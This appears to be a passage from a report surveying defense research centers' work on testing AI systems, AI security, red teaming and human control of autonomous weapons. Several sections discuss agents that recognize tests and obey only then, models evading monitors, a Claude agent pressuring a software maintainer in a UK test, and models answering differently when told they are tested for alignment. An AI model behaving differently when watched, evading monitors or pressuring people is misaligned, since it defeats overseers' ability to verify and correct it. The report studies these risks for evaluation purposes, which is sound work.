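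*Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025), a public paper from the contractor Modern Technology Solutions, suggests ways for defense testers to probe a language model that answers questions from a fixed collection of documents. Testers can ask questions whose correct answer is no, or whose answer isn't in the documents, to see whether the model makes something up. They can put a false claim in a question to see whether the model corrects it. They can also reply "Are you sure?" to a correct answer to see whether the model abandons it.

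These tests address a weakness of training on human ratings, which rewards models for agreeing with people. A staff officer whose assistant confirms every mistaken assumption is worse off than one with no assistant. But O'Brien assumes a system that only answers questions, and an agent that can spend money or change files also needs tests of its actions.

IDA reports that its researchers Sara Jordan and David Sparrow led a webinar for a Pentagon information center on testing AI-enabled systems. They covered simulation, model transparency, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software has a given property. They also argued for involving testers early, while developers can still change the design.

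### Lincoln Laboratory

Lincoln Laboratory's public AI work includes tools for engineers, such as the open-source rAI-toolbox. The toolbox helps developers measure and improve the robustness of their models, meaning how well performance holds up when inputs change or someone attacks the system.

A common robustness test starts with an image that a model classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a truck. Software calculates which small changes to the pixels are most likely to cause a wrong answer, then applies them up to a fixed limit. The changes are often too small for a person to notice. The tester repeats this for thousands of images and counts how often the answer changes. Developers can then train the model on the altered images and run the test again.

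This work is most useful for preventing an enemy from taking control of an AI system. A model that resists altered images is harder to fool, and the same approach applies to an agent that encounters hidden instructions in a supplier's invoice. The work does much less about misalignment, because a robust agent that has learned the wrong goal will pursue that goal reliably even under attack.

Lincoln staff have also addressed human control directly. MORS's *AI26 Agenda* (2026), the program for an April 2026 meeting of the Military Operations Research Society, lists a session on "supporting meaningful human control" through ethical principles and technical governance. Diane Staheli of Lincoln Laboratory was due to lead it with Bob Underwood of Design West Technologies. The session's title is weak evidence of what it covered, since the speakers could have discussed shutdown mechanisms, paperwork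 or weapons policy.

Web searches found no public Lincoln work on loss of control and turned up only the agenda. They did not cover the laboratory's own website, the full run of its annual reports or its staff's arXiv papers, so they are weak evidence of what Lincoln has published on evaluating language models or securing AI systems. A laboratory of that size may well have published work that a general search would miss.

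### What 300 clean trials can prove

A center can use reliability statistics to put an upper limit on a system's failure rate from test results, if certain assumptions hold. If testers order the depot's agent to stop 300 times and it stops every time, they can't conclude that it never fails. But if the trials are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent, so testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Engineers often approximate this limit with the rule of three, which divides three by the number of clean trials.

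Now suppose the agent sometimes recognizes that it is being tested, and always obeys when it does. Let *r* be the share of trials it recognizes and *q* its failure rate when it believes the situation is real. It can fail only in trials it doesn't recognize, so its failure rate in the test is (1 − *r*) × *q*. The 300 clean trials still show that this product is below about 1 percent. If the agent recognizes 90 percent of trials, *q* could be as high as 10 percent.

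| Share of trials recognized | Upper bound on real-world failure rate after 300 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a 1% bound | Chance that an agent with a 5% real-world failure rate passes all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | about 300 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 50% | 2% | about 600 | 0.05% |
| 90% | 10% | about 3,000 | 22% |
| 99% | 99% | about 30,000 | 86% |

At 99 percent recognition, the test is practically worthless because it can't rule out an agent that disobeys almost every real order. The last column shows that an agent that ignores one order in 20 would almost certainly fail without test recognition but would probably pass with 99 percent recognition.

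The calculation assumes that the agent's unrecognized trials resemble real use, that it never mistakes real use for a test, and that testers score every result correctly. It also assumes that the agent recognizes each trial independently of the others, which is probably too optimistic. Test scenarios tend to share features, such as a fictional company or unusually tidy files. If one shared clue identifies every trial as a test, the agent recognizes either all 300 or none. With a 90 percent chance that it recognizes them all, even an agent that disobeys every real order would pass at least 90 percent of the time. In that case, clean results would set no bound on how often the agent disobeys real orders, whether there were 300 trials or 30,000.

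There is good evidence that models can recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human baseline was 0.92. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats. These were 2025 models, and current ones are much more capable.

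This score can't directly replace *r* in the calculation, because the researchers asked the models to look for tests. A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, and one that does recognize a test may behave no differently, or even worse, as Claude did in the Anthropic evaluation described earlier. If models take more risks when they think a situation isn't real, tests could overstate the danger. When a model behaves well in a test, testers can't interpret the result without knowing what the model believed about the situation.

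IDA's statisticians have worked on the ordinary version of this problem. Medlin and Lillard (2019) used the F-35 fighter to show how to estimate reliability from few or no failures by combining data on components, subsystems and the whole aircraft. Such methods can reduce the number of new trials that testers need. An F-35 component doesn't change its behavior because a flight is a test. For an agent that recognizes tests, however, adding earlier data could make the estimate worse, because that data would usually come from tests as well.

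### How far safety engineering can stretch

A safety engineer might reply that the depot doesn't have to rely on the agent's good behavior. It could install a cutoff that the agent can't reach, and test that instead. If the cutoff revokes the agent's passwords from a separate computer, 300 clean trials of the cutoff provide the usual evidence of reliability, because it no longer matters whether the agent recognizes the test. Tate's framework allows this, since an assurance case can combine evidence about the machine with evidence about everything around it. The depot would still have to show that the agent can't reach the cutoff, which becomes harder as agents get better at finding flaws in software.

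Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also supports the reply. Older techniques, such as fault trees, trace an accident back to a part that broke. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, so it can also find accidents in which every part worked. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, they ask how it could cause harm, for example by coming too late, and what could make that happen.

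At the depot, one hazardous state would be an agent that spends beyond its authority. The supply officer can stop it, but the stop order might come too late. If the agent places orders every few seconds and the officer sees a summary once a day, it could spend the month's budget in a morning without malfunctioning. A test of whether the agent obeys would miss this problem, because the agent would stop if anyone told it to.

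Defense testers have started to use STPA for language models. In *TE of AI Enabled System Case Study*, Charnetzki (2025) applied it to systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Even experts found it slow and difficult to write a reasonably complete list of hazards from scratch, so the project built a general model of how such systems work, which testers can reuse and adapt.

Two studies from outside the defense centers apply the method to loss of control. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) treat control as lost whenever a system leaves its safety limits. They go through each part of a simple control system, including the controller, its model of the world, its sensors and its delays, and list ways AI could make that part go wrong. They then try the list on a fictional intelligence agency that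 uses AI agents to monitor chats.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to current worries, a frontier AI company whose own coding agent can change the company's software. They used public documents to model a typical company and assumed it already had monitoring, human code review and restricted access. They then applied STPA and two related methods.

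The first related method checks a written plan for missing controls. In the published record, Carlucci and colleagues found an official with authority to expand an AI system's deployment but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. They also found no named person or team with authority to pause a system. Companies may have assigned these jobs internally, but an outsider can't verify this.

STPA itself identified timing problems. A safety team might correctly order an agent's shutdown, but too late, because approval is slow or the warning waits in a queue. The second related method, FRAM, looks for harm that builds up through normal work. It suggested that safeguards could weaken together as staff grant exceptions and retire alerts that never seem to catch anything. Replacing the model overnight could leave monitors tuned to its predecessor. Human reviewers might also read the agent's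 explanation before its code, then check the code against that explanation.

These findings are plausible, and tests of a model alone would not have produced them. But Carlucci and colleagues worked from public descriptions and had no data from inside a company, so they could not confirm that any of the problems occur in practice. They also declined to rank the problems by likelihood or severity. They used language models to generate many of the candidate scenarios they reviewed, which may have affected what the analysis covered.

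Both studies also leave out the hardest case, an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. Barrett and colleagues exclude alignment, and they leave groups of agents and systems that improve themselves for later work. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an evasive agent would violate that assumption. STPA can show that a shutdown order might arrive late, and analysts could add an agent that hides its activity as another cause of missing feedback. But STPA can't estimate how likely an agent is to hide its activity, which requires studying the model itself.

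### How the two centers compare

IDA's record is uneven in naming, analyzing, measuring and responding to loss of control. Its public work names unintended behavior, but nothing found so far names loss of control in the researchers' sense. The 2020 Air Force briefing analyzes why testers can't predict the behavior of a system whose reasoning they don't understand, which is a large part of the problem. Assurance cases are a serious response, and could cover whether a system obeys a stop order as easily as whether it navigates correctly. No public IDA experiment found so far measures how often an AI system resists or evades control, though IDA advertises the red teaming and statistical skills that such an experiment would need.

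Lincoln's score is lower and less certain. The conference session mentions human control, but the laboratory's robustness tools measure and address a different risk, that a model will fail when its inputs change. No analysis or measurement of loss of control turned up. Lincoln builds and tests prototypes, so if it has studied whether agents obey their operators, that work is at least as likely to be in a larger program's technical report as in a paper on AI safety. The SEI also builds things, but it treats AI red teaming as a separate subject of study.

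## AI security and dangerous capabilities in the work of the Software Engineering Institute

The SEI came to AI from computer security, and most of its public work on AI risk follows that field's approach, in which an adversary finds a weakness in a system and uses it to steal something, cause damage or take control. When the institute announced an incident response team for AI, its director, Paul Nielsen, warned of vulnerabilities that "may be exploited by adversaries against national assets", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. The announcement also mentioned AI that people deploy improperly or deliberately misuse. Improper deployment might include a system that learned the wrong goal in training, though nothing suggests that anyone intended this meaning.

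### Danger with and without an adversary

Misalignment does not require an adversary. If nobody hid instructions in invoices, the Army depot purchasing agent that obeys such instructions would be safe, but the misaligned agent would still substitute whatever parts were in stock. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), drawing on earlier work by Dung, calls misalignment "the ordinary result" of creating AI through machine learning and denies that it comes from faulty architecture or training.

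The two dangers can overlap. An attacker who tampers with training data might teach the agent to prefer a particular supplier, which would give it the wrong goal. Security researchers call this data poisoning and study it routinely. Some defenses also work against both dangers. For example, an agent that cannot approve its own purchases can do only limited damage, whether an attacker or its training caused it to misbehave. But a team that starts by asking who would attack a system has little reason to examine one that nobody is attacking.

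### An incident response team for AI

The AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) became partly operational in August 2023 and fully operational that October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. It deals with AI systems that defense and national security organizations use or care about. The SEI modeled it on conventional computer security teams, the first of which was the institute's own CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). AISIRT consists of an incident response element, a toolset for discovering AI vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them, and a situational awareness service.

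At the 2024 RSA Conference, a security industry meeting, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill described the team's first six months. McIlvenny named three kinds of vulnerability: traditional software vulnerabilities, weaknesses to adversarial machine learning, and flaws that lead to joint attacks on software and AI. An altered image that makes a classifier mistake a truck for a tank exploits the second kind. Graphics chip code that leaks data from memory is a traditional vulnerability, even if the chip is used to run a model.

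Their first lesson was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities", and they found these vulnerabilities throughout AI systems, not just in the models. Existing security processes were a good base, but the complexity of AI systems made problems harder to sort and diagnose, and tools for finding the vulnerabilities weren't ready. McIlvenny expected at least 20 percent of the team's structure to change. They also listed questions they couldn't yet answer. The ones Infosecurity Magazine reports concern regulation, privacy, intellectual property and governance, not systems that act against their operators' wishes.

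### Coordinated disclosure for flaws that may have no fix

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the vendor or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The coordinator checks the report, alerts other vendors whose products share the flaw, and gives them time to fix it before publishing. The flaw usually gets a number in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can refer to it the same way. SEI staff were thinking about extending this system to AI before ChatGPT existed. The SEI presentation *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) covered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers.

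AI makes vulnerability disclosure harder partly because companies build many products on the same model. A flaw in one product may exist in dozens, but people who find it often tell only one vendor, as McIlvenny explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) give an example in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a paper led by two SEI researchers. OpenAI patched a weakness that let outsiders extract training data from its models, and Google later released models with the same weakness. Vendors also differ on whether they acknowledge AI-specific vulnerabilities, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025).

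Some AI flaws have no known fix. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to defend models against altered images, with little progress. A coordinator can't delay publishing such a flaw until a patch is ready, because there may never be one. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording the weakness as a class and each specific attack on it as a separate vulnerability. They also recommend longer disclosure periods and layers of protection around the model. They cite Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, as a precedent. The industry couldn't remove those flaws, so engineers patched the known attacks and made new ones harder.

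In July 2026 Carnegie Mellon University described FLARE-AI, an open-source platform that partly addresses the reporting problem. SEI experts helped develop it. Anyone can use its form to report an AI flaw, vulnerability or incident and choose who receives the report. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, whose experts review the report with AISIRT and arrange disclosure to the affected companies if they think disclosure is warranted. The university also presents the platform as a possible link to the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that recent federal initiatives call for.

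### Where a misaligned agent would fit

If a mechanic reported the depot agent's substitutions, AISIRT would have no vulnerability to manage under McIlvenny's 2024 definition. The code has no bug, so this isn't a traditional software vulnerability. Nobody manipulated the agent's training or inputs, so it isn't adversarial machine learning, and there was no other attack.

FLARE-AI would still accept the report, because its form also covers flaws and incidents. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue that algorithmic flaws, a broader category than security vulnerabilities, need their own disclosure process. AISIRT's reviewers would have a good reason to act on the mechanic's report. If the behavior comes from the underlying model, agents at other depots probably share it, and a coordinator's job is to tell everyone affected. A CVE number would be harder to justify,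 since the CVE list is for weaknesses someone can exploit.

A dishonest supplier could turn the misalignment into an exploitable weakness, which the security view would cover. A supplier who learned that the agent prefers whatever is in stock could fill a warehouse with poor parts and win repeated orders without touching the software. But the depot's problem would become a vulnerability only once someone dishonest noticed it, and by then the mechanics might have been getting the wrong parts for months.

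An agent that attacks other people's systems fits more easily within AISIRT's remit. The founding announcement gave the team responsibility for "threats and security incidents emerging from advances in AI", which is broader than its list of vulnerabilities. In the UK test of July 2026, a Claude agent pressured a software maintainer, who could have reported an ordinary attempt to insert malicious code. A response team would have known how to handle that report. But the testers needed to find out why their agent did it, and patching the maintainer's project would not help with that. Searches found no public AISIRT analysis of a misaligned agent.

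### Red teams for AI and for computer networks

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should become a specialty within cyber red teaming. A cyber red team adopts a particular attacker's goals, resources and methods and tests a whole system under rules agreed with its owner. AI red teams often test only the model. For example, they may look for prompts that make it produce forbidden text without checking whether an attacker could find the same text with a web search. A real attacker takes the easiest way in, which may be a stolen password for the server that hosts the model.

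Sinha and colleagues rely mainly on an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. Every AI paper described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported scanning a system or exploiting its conventional software. This is strong evidence that the two research communities publish separately, but weaker evidence about practice, because teams that work for companies or the military often can't publish. Sinha and colleagues also report no trial in which a combined team found more problems than two separate teams did. Their case rests on reasoning and on cyber red teams' record of adapting to the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

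They recommend that cyber teams estimate each AI component's value to the mission, test under varied conditions to catch rare failures, and bring in outside experts where needed, such as virologists for a test about weapons. They recommend that AI teams write down an explicit threat model (who might attack, why and how), agree on rules of engagement with the system's owner, follow disclosure procedures, and share maintained tools.

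Some critics want separate disclosure centers and bug bounties for AI because they think AI is fundamentally different from other software and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the distinction and take whatever route is easiest. This argument is convincing for attacks, but it doesn't address systems that go wrong when nobody is attacking them.

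The paper does mention misalignment, which Sinha and colleagues see as a substantial departure from existing threat models because "the software itself is presented as the adversary". They suggest a parallel with insider threats. In September 2025 they judged that misaligned systems appeared to pose "very little risk" or had shown misalignment only in artificial scenarios, but added that the concern might grow as agents became more capable. The first judgment is now out of date because the UK incident reached a real software project.

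Their method for choosing what to test is also poorly suited to misalignment. They advise teams to weigh each vulnerability's risk against its likelihood of exploitation, and to build profiles of attackers from threat intelligence. A misaligned agent can do harm without anyone exploiting it, so its likelihood of exploitation, taken literally, would be zero however much harm it could do. A team could instead estimate the likelihood that the agent acts on its own, but that would require records of how agents have behaved, and intelligence about criminals and foreign governments would be of little use.

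### Soldiers' trust in armed robots

The SEI also works on users' trust in AI. In 2023, the Pentagon and the SEI established the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which develops ways to check that AI systems are trustworthy before they reach users. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system about as much as its performance warrants.

The most detailed public results found for this report come from an Army laboratory working under CaTE. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop wargame to live fire. In the wargame, 13 soldiers planned attacks first with no robots, then with the armed drones and four-legged robots projected for 2030, and then with a larger set projected for 2040. At the other events, soldiers operated the machines in a virtual environment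 or took them on exercises, and filled in questionnaires before and after.

Mezzacappa and colleagues wanted a questionnaire specific to weapons, because existing ones, including IDA's, seemed too general for combat. Theirs asked soldiers to choose between an AI system and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways, produced four factors. One was negatively related to the others even though its questions were positive about trust. The researchers concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, and blamed some confusing questions.

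The hardware was unreliable too. The live-fire drone trial ended when all three drones had broken, and only four of six soldiers could complete a round of practice with the armed robot because it malfunctioned. Soldiers who see a weapon break have good reason to trust it less. Like IDA's experiments on trust, this work is relevant to passive loss of control but not to whether a machine would accept correction.

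### What models can do for an attacker

The SEI comes closer to the concerns of frontier AI researchers in its work on cyber capability. OpenAI approached the institute in 2023 about how to evaluate language models on cybersecurity, and staff of both organizations published a white paper the next year. At the time, people often judged models by exam questions, and one preliminary study had found that GPT-3.5 Turbo aced a common exam in penetration testing (authorized hacking to find weaknesses). The white paper's authors thought this revealed little about real work, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models*. They proposed testing models on the same kinds of knowledge as human professionals:

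- Theoretical knowledge is what a textbook contains, such as how a common attack works.
- Practical knowledge is the ability to solve a self-contained problem, such as finding the flaw in a short program.
- Applied knowledge is the ability to reach a broad goal in an open-ended situation, such as getting into a company's network and finding its payroll records.

The white paper's 14 recommendations fall under four headings: define the real task, represent it appropriately, make the evaluation robust, and frame the results appropriately. One of them, which the technology site OODA Loop reproduces, is that evaluators should be clear about whether they are measuring capability or risk, since a judgment about risk needs a threat model. Two models might be equally good at finding software flaws but pose different risks because one runs only on its developer's monitored servers and anyone can download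 the other.

These recommendations rest more on professional experience than on experiments, and they have held up well. The SEI researchers also expected language models to support human security staff, not to work autonomously, and that forecast has not held up. In 2024, the tools for generating enough practical and applied tests didn't exist. Frontier agents can now carry out complex cybersecurity tasks on their own, including finding previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to *The AI Security Landscape* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum adds that the latest gains follow long-term trends rather than a sudden jump. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) surveyed 100 papers on security agents and found that 95 percent supported fully autonomous operation. It concludes that evaluations should measure safety, cost and human oversight as well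 as final results.

This progress also threatens the disclosure process that the SEI helped build, which depends on vendors having time to write a patch. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery*, from the European Union's counterpart to CERT/CC, cites a Google estimate that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation has fallen to minus seven days. By that estimate, attackers typically strike before a patch exists. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* calls the practice of finding, disclosing and patching flaws in sequence over weeks and months "fundamentally broken".

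### The SEI's newer work on agents

In January 2026 the Software Engineering Institute's home page featured a white paper on the security of language-model agents, which reviews academic surveys, informal industry literature and real cases. Web searches found no SEI paper from 2026 on the cyber capabilities of frontier models, but they could not cover the institute's own site directly and could easily have missed a recent study. In its public work, the SEI has named and analyzed dangerous cyber capability and explained how to measure it, but the searches found no SEI measurement of a current frontier model. The SEI has still done much more on this subject than on misalignment, which the 2025 red-teaming paper covers in a few sentences.

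The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) has a method suited to studying harm without an adversary. A podcast in the *SEI Digital Library* features its researchers' work on applying STPA to AI systems. STPA is a hazard analysis that looks for accidents in which every part works. We found no SEI study that applies STPA to a misaligned agent, although the institute employs people who could do the hazard analysis and red teaming that such a study would need.

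## Human control and unintended escalation in the work of CNA

CNA began studying AI through its work on military operations. Its analysts examine cases in which troops or missile crews fired at the wrong target, and in much of their public AI research they study how autonomous machines would change the odds of such mistakes. Some of those mistakes could start or widen a war. Unintended escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that no responsible human decided on, and AI could cause it in at least three ways.

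Consider an armed US Navy boat with no crew, patrolling near a Chinese frigate:

- The machine acts wrongly. The boat's software mistakes a flare for a missile and fires on the frigate.
- The machine acts as designed, but the other side misreads it. The boat turns sharply to avoid a collision, and the frigate's captain thinks it is attacking.
- A decision aid pushes people toward force. Software at headquarters reports that the frigate is about to fire, and an admiral orders a strike.

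The last case fits the definition only loosely because a human makes the decision. It belongs here if the admiral would have held fire given accurate information about the frigate.

### Drones at sea

CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* summarizes a study of how drones expected between 2017 and 2025 would affect competition between states at sea, short of war. The researchers reviewed past operations with unmanned systems in depth. They distinguished accidental escalation, in which an unreliable drone strays into sensitive waters or fires when it shouldn't, from inadvertent escalation, in which a force crosses a limit it didn't know the other side had set.

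CNA's example of inadvertent escalation is China's 2016 seizure of a US underwater drone. China called the drone a "hazard to navigation", while the United States called it a "sovereign immune vessel" and said the seizure was unlawful. Better software would not have settled the dispute, because the two countries disagreed about what the drone was and how other navies should treat it.

Drones can also help calm a crisis. With no crew at risk, a commander can wait when a drone is under threat, and losing one creates less pressure to retaliate. The Forge, an Australian defense website, cites findings by the researcher Lin-Greenberg that the loss of a drone tends to provoke a milder response than the loss of a crewed aircraft. But the absence of a crew may also make commanders readier to send a drone on a provocative mission, and rivals readier to seize it.

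CNA concluded that a gap in policy and guidance was already affecting the Navy's drone operations. It urged the United States to clarify which legal standards it supports and how the rules of engagement apply to unmanned systems. CNAS (2024) later proposed confidence-building measures for these systems to prevent incidents that might inflame tensions with China. Both proposals aim partly to keep the other side from misinterpreting what an unmanned system does, which testing the system can't prevent. The CNA summary doesn't mention general AI, meaning AI that can handle a wide range of tasks as people do.

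### Control before the trigger

Many participants in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have wanted a human to approve each use of force. CNA (2018) tested that idea against records of US operations, in which humans had approved the shots, often mistakenly. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties.

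In Kunar province in 2011, for example, soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week saw figures digging on a nearby ridge, one apparently with a weapon slung over the back. Their commander approved an attack in self-defense. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the attack killed one and wounded four.

One of the Iraq cases involved an automated system, the Patriot missile battery. On April 2, 2003, two Navy F/A-18s were flying home from a raid on Baghdad. An early-warning aircraft had reported them as friendly, but the Patriot system classified the lead jet as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the launchers into operating mode without checking the track, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later, killing the pilot. Having a human involved added almost no safety because he hadn't looked at the information that contradicted the system's classification.

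CNA therefore recommended spreading human control across the whole targeting process. After a 2009 incident in Afghanistan that killed at least 26 civilians by US estimates, the international force there began to plan for civilian risk before each operation. It placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for heavy weapons, and watched an area long enough to learn what was normal there. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent reduction in mission effectiveness or increase in friendly losses. This evidence is stronger than most in the AI debate, but it comes from human soldiers, and autonomous weapons may fail differently.

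The same study cites early data in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary cars but were never at fault. They obeyed the rules of the road but failed to anticipate drivers who didn't. CNA used this to argue that a weapon must do more than comply with the laws of war. The point also applies to escalation, since an autonomous boat could follow its rules of engagement and still alarm a frigate's captain. The study's recommendations aim to prevent the use of force against the wrong people, and none of them deals with a system that resists its operators.

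A year later the Navy staff sponsored a broader plan, *AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019), which followed a standard risk-management method: establish the context, identify the risks, analyze them and suggest ways to reduce them. Lewis listed accidental escalation as a safety issue, along with civilian casualties and friendly fire, and complained that the Pentagon's interest in AI ethics was crowding out safety. He wanted the Navy to put someone in charge of AI risk and to run regular experiments on how people and machines work together.

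Much of Lewis's concern was about trust. He describes a Georgia Tech experiment in which a robot labeled as an emergency guide led people through an unfamiliar building. The robot went the wrong way, circled or shut down, yet all the subjects followed it in an apparent emergency afterward. Lewis argued that forces need a "Goldilocks" level of trust, which is close to what the SEI calls calibrated trust. In December 2019, according to his CNA staff profile, *Larry Lewis*, he wrote that the Pentagon had done little about its promises on AI safety.

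### What a human reviewer changes

A rare error becomes likely if a machine has enough chances to make it. Suppose the Navy boat has a 0.1 percent chance of mistakenly committing a hostile act each time it meets a foreign ship. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in 500 encounters is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent.

Now add a sailor who reviews each hostile act before it happens and stops nine mistakes in ten. All the inputs below are invented.

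| Situation | Encounters | Chance of a mistaken act in each | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0.1% | 39% |
| Reviewer stops 9 mistakes in 10 | 500 | 0.01% | 5% |
| Same reviewer, but the link is down in 1 encounter in 5 and the boat acts alone | 500 | 0.028% | 13% |
| Reviewer trusts the boat and stops only half its mistakes | 500 | 0.05% | 22% |
| Reviewer stops 9 in 10, but the Navy sends out ten times as many boats | 5,000 | 0.01% | 39% |

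Review helps a great deal when it works. The third row matters because *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. The Patriot case resembles the fourth row, except that the operator stopped nothing. In the last row, the reviewer is as good as before, but the larger fleet cancels the benefit.

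The encounters may not be independent either, because boats that run the same software could all fail in the same unusual weather. For a given average error rate, this makes a year without any mistakes more likely, but it also makes mistakes more likely to happen together. A rival would find three mistaken attacks in one morning much harder to accept as accidents than a single attack.

Human review also does little to prevent misreading. The frigate's captain can't see whether a sailor approved the boat's sharp turn, and he might find the turn more threatening if he knew a sailor had approved it.

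### Decision aids in a nuclear crisis

CNA's most detailed work on escalation concerns nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) studied the United States, Russia and China for the State Department's arms control bureau. They reviewed the literature, tabulated how the three countries already use AI in their nuclear forces, and drew up hypothetical AI-equipped forces for about 2035. Experts from universities, think tanks and government then spent two one-day workshops considering how those forces might interact in a crisis.

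This method identifies mechanisms but does not estimate their probabilities. The Forge criticizes a CNA report on automated systems and escalation as "largely conceptual". The description fits this report, whether or not it is the one The Forge meant. However, there is no data from nuclear wars, so it is hard to see what a purely empirical study could have used.

McDonnell and colleagues distinguish accidental or unauthorized nuclear use from escalation that a leader chooses. They imagine accidental use resulting from two automated systems that interact badly. One passes launch authority to the most senior official who can still communicate with the forces, and the other distributes launch orders. If the first malfunctions, the second could spread an unauthorized order with little time to stop it.

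Their examples of decision aids are more unsettling, because in some of them nothing breaks:

- A headquarters loses contact with several early-warning sensors. The cause is a technical fault, but the software flags a likely attack.
- Wars are rare, so most training data comes from peacetime. Software trained on it treats a massive cyberattack as grounds for a nuclear response. In a war that has already killed thousands, a cyberattack in place of a missile strike might be a step toward de-escalation.
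- A leader asks whether an enemy nuclear attack is likely. The software answers yes because it puts the probability just above 50 percent, and the leader takes the answer to mean something closer to certainty.

Speed makes all of these problems worse. If each country adopts AI to decide faster than its rivals, all of their leaders may have less time to decide. AI could also help, for instance by giving earlier warning of an attack. McDonnell and colleagues think the net effect will depend on details such as training data and how people use the tools.

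CNA did this research between October 2021 and February 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when the idea of a leader putting questions to software was still speculative. In January 2026, Annett and Giordano described plans to put commercial language models such as xAI's Grok on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* presents AI's ability to cut decision times from days to minutes as a reason to adopt smaller, AI-enabled staffs. This speed could give commanders more time to think, or it could lead to the race that McDonnell and colleagues feared.

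Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect their users' judgment. A former senior military official told the outlet that a few weeks into any conflict, commanders start demanding new targets and asking how fast their staffs can generate them.

### Language models in war games

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) gave 20 language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the role of a national leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to change another government's policy. Each prompt included a low or high forecast for each of five factors, which were the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. The model then rated its willingness to order the war from 0 to 100.

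Five forecasts, each with two possible settings, combine into 32 scenarios. Each of the 20 models judged every scenario ten times, then ten more times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, for a total of 12,800 judgments. The added sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and the score fell for every model. The drop was smallest for Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 5.4 points, and largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

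The sentence also changed which factors mattered. The table shows how much a model's scores change, in standard deviations, when each factor goes from low to high. High success and support raise willingness to start the war, and high levels of the other three factors lower it.

| Factor | Effect without the sentence | Effect with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
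| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The probability of success was the most important factor for 17 models without the sentence, while civilian victims were the most important factor for 12 models with it. But the weight on civilian victims rose only slightly, and the increase could be due to chance. The order changed mainly because the arguments in favor of war lost influence. An evaluator who looked only at the average score would have seen 20 models become more peaceful and missed this.

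Chupilkin doesn't interpret the result as deception. A more innocent explanation is that a model could read the sentence as an instruction to give the answer most people would approve of. Under either explanation, a military tester who announces the purpose of a test may measure behavior that won't appear in use. The version without the sentence isn't a clean measure of ordinary behavior either, since a bare list of five forecasts looks a lot like a test.

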